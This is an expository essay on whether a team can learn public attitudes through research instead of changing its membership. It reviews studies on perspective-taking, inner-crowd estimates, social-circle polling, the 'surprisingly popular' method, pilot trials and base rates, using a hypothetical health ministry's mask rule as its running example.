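Diversity has little effect on the average team's performance, so a team of careful reasoners might do better to study the public than to change its members. The team can research how passengers feel about a mask rule, just as it can research the infection rate. A careful reasoner can find out how many people distrust the health ministry without sharing their distrust.

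If this reply is right, the argument fails at step 4, because a team could get the missing knowledge without adding anyone. Whether it is right depends on how well a team can find out what other people think. The team can try to imagine their views, ask them, make better use of what its own members know, or watch what people do.

### Imagining another person's view

Imagining another person's perspective is easy to try, and most people expect it to help them judge that person. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) gave 336 online workers descriptions of tests in which people judge others. About 68% predicted that test-takers would do better if they tried to take the other person's perspective.

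Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments to test whether telling people to take another person's perspective helps them judge that person more accurately. Participants read emotions from faces, decided whether a smile was fake, or predicted which films, jokes or activities a partner or a stranger would like. Across all the experiments, people who received the instruction were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who received the instruction would score higher than someone who did not about 44% of the time.

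The instruction tended to make people rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate. Eyal and colleagues point out that relying less on oneself helps automatically when two people are already known to disagree. The vaccine team, whose own answers implied that 95% of the public would accept, would therefore gain some accuracy by moving away from that figure. But its members would first have to know that the public is less willing than they are, and they cannot learn how much less by imagining a stranger's thoughts.

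In the last experiment, 104 people predicted how their romantic partners would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. The couples had been together for ten years on average. Some people spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about the questions.

| What the predictor did first | Exact answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
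| Nothing in particular | 4.9 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 4.0 |
| Asked about half the questions (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.6 |

Random guessing would give about three exact answers. On average, the predictors believed they had got about 14 right, and those who had asked were hardly more confident than those who had only imagined. A team that spends an afternoon imagining passengers may therefore wrongly feel that it understands them.

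However, the people who received no instructions were already trying to predict someone's views. A reminder to consider passengers' feelings might still help a ministry that had forgotten about them.

### Averaging with an imagined opponent

Imagining someone else's view has worked better for estimating quantities. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) ran five experiments with 6,425 British and American adults. People gave an estimate, then a second one from the point of view of someone they often disagreed with. The average of the two was more accurate than the average of two ordinary guesses. Imagining the view of a friend they usually agreed with worked no better than guessing again, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*.

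Suppose a team member expects 85% of passengers to wear masks, and the true figure is 55%. The member then imagines a stubborn uncle's view and estimates 35%. The first estimate is 30 points too high and the second is 20 points too low, so their average, 60%, is only 5 points too high. Opposite errors cancelled in the same way when Keck and Tang mixed intuitive and analytical guessers.

These results are compatible with those of Eyal and colleagues because the researchers measured different things. Eyal and colleagues compared each prediction with what the other person said or felt. Van de Calseyde and Efendić compared the average with the true quantity, so the imagined opponent did not have to resemble a real one. Even if the uncle expected 70% of passengers to comply, a caricature of him would still have improved the forecast.

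The method can also make a forecast worse. Averaging helps when the second estimate is closer to the truth than the first, or is on the other side of the truth and less than three times as far away. When the first estimate is 85%, any lower second estimate helps. If the member had started at 60%, only a second estimate between 40% and 60% would help, so the uncle's 35% would make the forecast worse.

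This may explain why later tests gave mixed results. The commentary *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* reanalysed the experiments and found no reliable benefit after allowing the method's effect to vary by question. A poster by van de Calseyde and Efendić (2020) reported that the method did much worse when the true answer was close to 0% or 100%. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* later reported three more experiments, with 2,884 people, in which the method improved answers to difficult questions but worsened answers to easier ones. A team with a blind spot may not realise that a question is difficult.

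In an experiment described in The Psychologist, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to consider how their first estimate might be wrong before making another. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for people who just guessed twice. This suggests that people can improve their estimates by looking for their own mistakes, without imagining anyone in particular or knowing how others think.

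A second opinion from oneself is still much less useful than one from somebody else. In three guessing competitions with 1.2 million guesses, averaging many guesses by one person was barely more accurate than averaging two guesses by different people.

Imagination may be more useful when people can see other people's real answers. In experiments in *When Guessing What Another Person Would Say Is Better Than Giving Your Own Opinion*, people made an estimate, saw a sample of other people's estimates, and then gave either their own best estimate or a guess at what another person would say. People usually give others' opinions too little weight, and guessing what someone else would say seems to reduce that habit.

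### Asking people about the people they know

Pollsters usually ask people what they themselves will do. Some will not admit to an unpopular choice, and many others will not answer at all. Asking respondents about other people can partly solve both problems.

In one version, called a citizen forecast, pollsters ask people who will win an election. Andreas Graefe reported in 2014 that most respondents had named the eventual winner in 193 of 217 American surveys held between 1932 and 2012. In another version, the social-circle question, pollsters ask respondents what share of their friends, relatives, colleagues and other contacts will vote for each candidate. People know their contacts better than they know the country, and each respondent adds information about people the pollster never reached.

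*Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) compared this question with the usual one in two American polls and one French poll. *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison in the Netherlands and Sweden. The table shows how many percentage points the predicted vote shares were from the result, averaged over candidates or parties.

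| Election | Asking about own vote | Asking about social circle |
|---|---|---|
| United States 2016, GfK poll | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| United States 2016, University of Southern California poll | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| France 2017, first round | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France 2017, second round | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands 2017 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sweden 2018 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The social-circle question had a lower average error every time, but in both American polls it was worse at predicting the margin between Clinton and Trump. Much of its improvement in the GfK poll came from minor candidates, who received 5.7% of the vote. People's own intentions had put them at 10.6% and the social-circle answers at 6.1%. Clinton finished 2.1 points ahead of Trump nationally, while the question about people's own intentions gave her a lead of 3.0 points and the social-circle question gave her 6.5. In the other American poll, both questions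 wrongly put Trump ahead, the social-circle question by more.

Answers to the social-circle question predicted the winner in nine of the 11 swing states in the GfK poll and eight in the other. Answers to the usual question predicted five and seven, and an average of thousands of state polls predicted six. But the two polls had only about 27 and 44 respondents per state, so luck probably affected these results.

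People can also be wrong about friends who have changed their minds. The Dutch Labour Party won 5.7% of the vote in 2017 and fell from 38 seats to 9. Respondents' answers about their social circles had predicted 14.0%, and their own voting intentions 10.2%. The survey took place more than a month before the election, and some respondents may still have thought of friends as Labour voters.

The results for turnout are more relevant to a health ministry, because voting, like wearing a mask, is something people think they ought to do. In the first round in France, people's answers about themselves implied a turnout of 90%, while their answers about their contacts implied 75%. Actual turnout was 76%. In the United States, turnout was about 55%, but even the answers about contacts implied 73% and 76%. People who answer political surveys may be unusually likely to vote and to have friends who vote.

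A selected team might try to save money by asking its own members about their friends. Galesic and colleagues warn that social-circle answers from an unrepresentative sample will probably be biased. In their data, Clinton voters reported after the 2016 election that about 68% of their social circles had voted for her. A team of Clinton voters would therefore have estimated her share at 100% from their own votes and 68% from their friends' votes, when the true figure was 48%. Asking about friends would have removed about three fifths of the error but left the estimate 20 points too high.

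Citizen forecasts have a different weakness, because respondents have to judge a whole country and may repeat what they have read in the news. In 2016, respondents to the University of Southern California poll gave Clinton a 53% chance of winning and Trump 43%. After the 2020 election, Galesic (2020) reported that both questions about other people had largely produced more accurate forecasts than the traditional one. But the answers to both had also suggested that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College, which he lost.

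### A trader's neighbour poll

In October 2024, before the American presidential election, a French trader who called himself Théo paid the polling firm YouGov to survey three swing states. Joe Nocera describes the poll in *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win* (2024). YouGov asked people how they would vote and how they thought their neighbours would vote. After seeing the results, Théo raised his bet on Trump from $30 million to $80 million. Nocera puts his profit at $85 million, while an analysis reported by The Block puts it at nearly $79 million.

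| State | Own vote | Neighbours' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Harris 49–46 | Trump 52–37 |
| Pennsylvania | Harris 49–47 | Trump 52–37 |
| Wisconsin | Trump 48–47 | Trump 52–36 |

Trump won all three states, each by less than 2 points. The neighbour question gave the right winner every time but overstated his lead by at least 13 points, while the usual question was off by at most 5. Knowing the winner is enough for someone betting on the result, but a ministry deciding how many masks to buy needs an accurate figure.

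The bet was also riskier than Théo thought. He gave Trump a 60% chance in each state and reasoned that Harris, who needed all three, had at most a 10% chance of winning the presidency. If the states were independent, her chance would have been 0.4³, or about 6%. But polls in similar states tend to be wrong in the same direction, and if the three states had always gone the same way, her chance would have been 40%. We can't tell from one successful bet which figure was closer.

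### Answers that are more popular than expected

Sometimes a few members of a group know something that the majority does not. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to use this knowledge without knowing who has it. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The group then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group had predicted.

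Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and historic city. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect to be outnumbered. In Prelec and colleagues' model, two thirds of people say yes, and these people expect 86% of everyone to say yes. The third who say no expect 71% to say yes. The average prediction is

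2/3 × 86% + 1/3 × 71% = 81%

Since only 67% really say yes, that answer is less popular than expected. The method therefore chooses no, which is correct.

The model assumes people know that 95% would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% would if it were not. They don't know which case is real, so each person predicts a percentage between the two. When the correct answer is no, 67% say yes, which is lower than anyone predicted.

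Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on the capitals. The art questions show how majority voting can fail to use what experts know. Art professionals knew that most works are cheap, so they tended to guess low. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

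The "surprisingly popular" method has helped less with forecasts. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, had 309 online workers predict 110 races in the 2018 American midterm elections. The method picked 88 winners and majority voting picked 87. Using only the predictions of people who had done well on a political quiz, the method picked 91 and majority voting 87.5, with ties counting as half. FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which used polls, picked 95. In their tests on American football, the method did slightly worse than majority voting with everyone's predictions and slightly better with only those of people who knew the sport.

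Lee, Danileiko and Vi describe a game that the method got wrong in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*. Only 22% of participants expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the group had predicted that 20% would, so the method chose the Browns, who lost. People who back an unpopular team may just be hopeful, unlike people who know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital, who have a fact that others lack.

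A rational team could use the method to find out whether it is ignoring a well-informed minority. But the method can't reveal that passengers resent the ministry if nobody on the team knows it. In a team of ten, one person's answer also changes the result by 10 percentage points, which is often more than the gap between the actual and predicted shares.

### Pilots, past behaviour and base rates

Instead of asking what passengers will do, the ministry could try the mask rule on a few train lines for a week and count the masks. If it observes 400 randomly chosen passengers and 55% comply, the margin of error is about

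2 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 400) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. Nobody has to explain their behaviour or even understand it. Passengers who feel insulted and passengers who copy whoever is sitting opposite all appear in the count, whether or not the team has thought of their reasons. Readers who tried the guessing game on other people before entering it were running a small pilot of this kind.

A pilot can also correct a mistake that experts and laypeople share, as Milkman and colleagues' trial did with the free rides to a pharmacy.

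However, a pilot may not predict what happens when a rule becomes national news. Politicians may take sides, and people who complied quietly on one line may join a protest once they hear that others are refusing. A small trial also misses effects that depend on how many people comply. If people mostly copy one another, compliance on a line where half the passengers wear masks may soon rise or fall a long way.

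When there is no time for a pilot, a group can use past behaviour to correct a survey. Suppose that before the last transport rule, 88% of passengers said they would comply, but only 66% did, three quarters as many. If 72% now say they will wear a mask, the same ratio gives a forecast of 54%. One earlier rule is weak evidence, but even a rough correction is probably better than taking people at their word, given how many survey respondents say they will vote and then don't.

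The team can also begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. If compliance with the last five transport rules was 48%, 52%, 55%, 61% and 64%, the average is 56%. A member who still expects 85% for masks would have to explain why compliance will be so much higher than it was for the earlier rules. Base rates are least useful for events without close precedents, such as the first weeks of a new epidemic, and a government may most need to understand the public in those cases.

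### Questions nobody thought to ask

Measurement is also limited by the questions a survey includes. If the ministry asks passengers about comfort, cost and fear of infection, it will not learn that some of them take the rule as an insult. A team member who felt insulted might have suggested asking about that. This is probably the best remaining argument for changing the team's members, because even if opinions can be measured, someone has to think of measuring them.

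In Eyal and colleagues' experiment with couples, people who asked their partners about 10 of the 20 questions became more accurate at predicting their partners' answers to those 10. On the other 10, they did no better than people who had not asked anything, even though they had just spent five minutes discussing their partner's opinions. Eyal and colleagues had expected this, because they chose questions that were unrelated to one another. Real attitudes overlap more, so knowing whether a passenger trusts the ministry may also help predict what that passenger thinks about masks. But the experiment does show that knowing what a person thinks about one subject need not help predict what they think about another.

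The evidence that different members would think of the questions a group misses consists mostly of examples. Stanovich and Toplak think a more varied laboratory might have noticed that religious people read the word "belief" differently. Tetlock values people with one big idea as a source of questions, even when they forecast badly. Neither example includes a comparison of the questions asked by teams with and without such members.

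Théo's poll is an example on the other side. Théo lived in Europe and told Nocera that he was not a Trump supporter. He learned about the neighbour question from academic research, not from sharing the outlook of the voters he thought the polls were missing. American pollsters lived among those voters but had mostly ignored the question.

A team can also look for questions it has failed to ask by holding open-ended interviews. Suppose that 5% of passengers have a reason for refusing that the team has never considered. The chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people has this reason is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10% for two new team members and 95% for 60 interviewees. Interviewees may hide their reasons or not know them, but so may new members.

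The ministry could improve its chances by recruiting people who are especially likely to have the missing reason, such as people who distrust officials. But it would already have to suspect that distrust matters, and then it could ask about distrust in its survey. Members chosen without such a suspicion are a very small sample of the public.

A member has some advantages over an interviewee. A member who attends every meeting hears the plan change and can object to a proposed poster that passengers would find patronising, while someone interviewed a month earlier never sees it. A member can also question how the team interprets its survey, for example by pointing out that "I don't mind masks" may not mean "I will wear one".

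Researchers could test how much this matters by having teams of careful reasoners and mixed teams each write ten survey questions about a planned rule. They could then put all the questions to the public and see which teams' questions best predicted compliance. A third group of teams, made up of careful reasoners who had first interviewed 60 people, would show whether changing the members added anything that interviews could not. The argument from unasked questions is plausible, but without an experiment like this, there is little evidence of how often such questions matter.

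### Comparing the costs

A survey can be very cheap. Rutchick and colleagues paid their online workers $1 each, although such workers are not a random sample of the public. Suppose a proper national survey costs £10,000 and two part-time team members cost £40,000 a year. A ministry that makes two forecasts of public behaviour a year would spend less by running a survey for each. One that makes 20 would spend less on the new members, but it would still not know what share of the public agrees with them.

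New members also help only if the others listen to them. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to Tango*, found that people working in pairs gave too little weight to their partner's estimates, especially when these differed greatly from their own. A newcomer whose view of passengers differs most from the team's may therefore have the least influence. A team can also ignore a survey, but the answers of 1,000 people are harder to dismiss as odd than one colleague's opinion.

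Sometimes a survey is impossible. A bank regulator who asks depositors whether they would withdraw their savings after a rumour may start the rumour. A government planning a surprise tax change cannot ask voters about it, and a minister who must respond to a riot by evening has no time to ask anyone. Past behaviour can still help, but someone must judge which earlier events were similar, and people who think differently may notice different similarities. The case for a permanently mixed team is therefore strongest where decisions are secret or urgent. For most other forecasts, the ministry could pay a few very different people to spend an afternoon criticising its questionnaire before sending it out.
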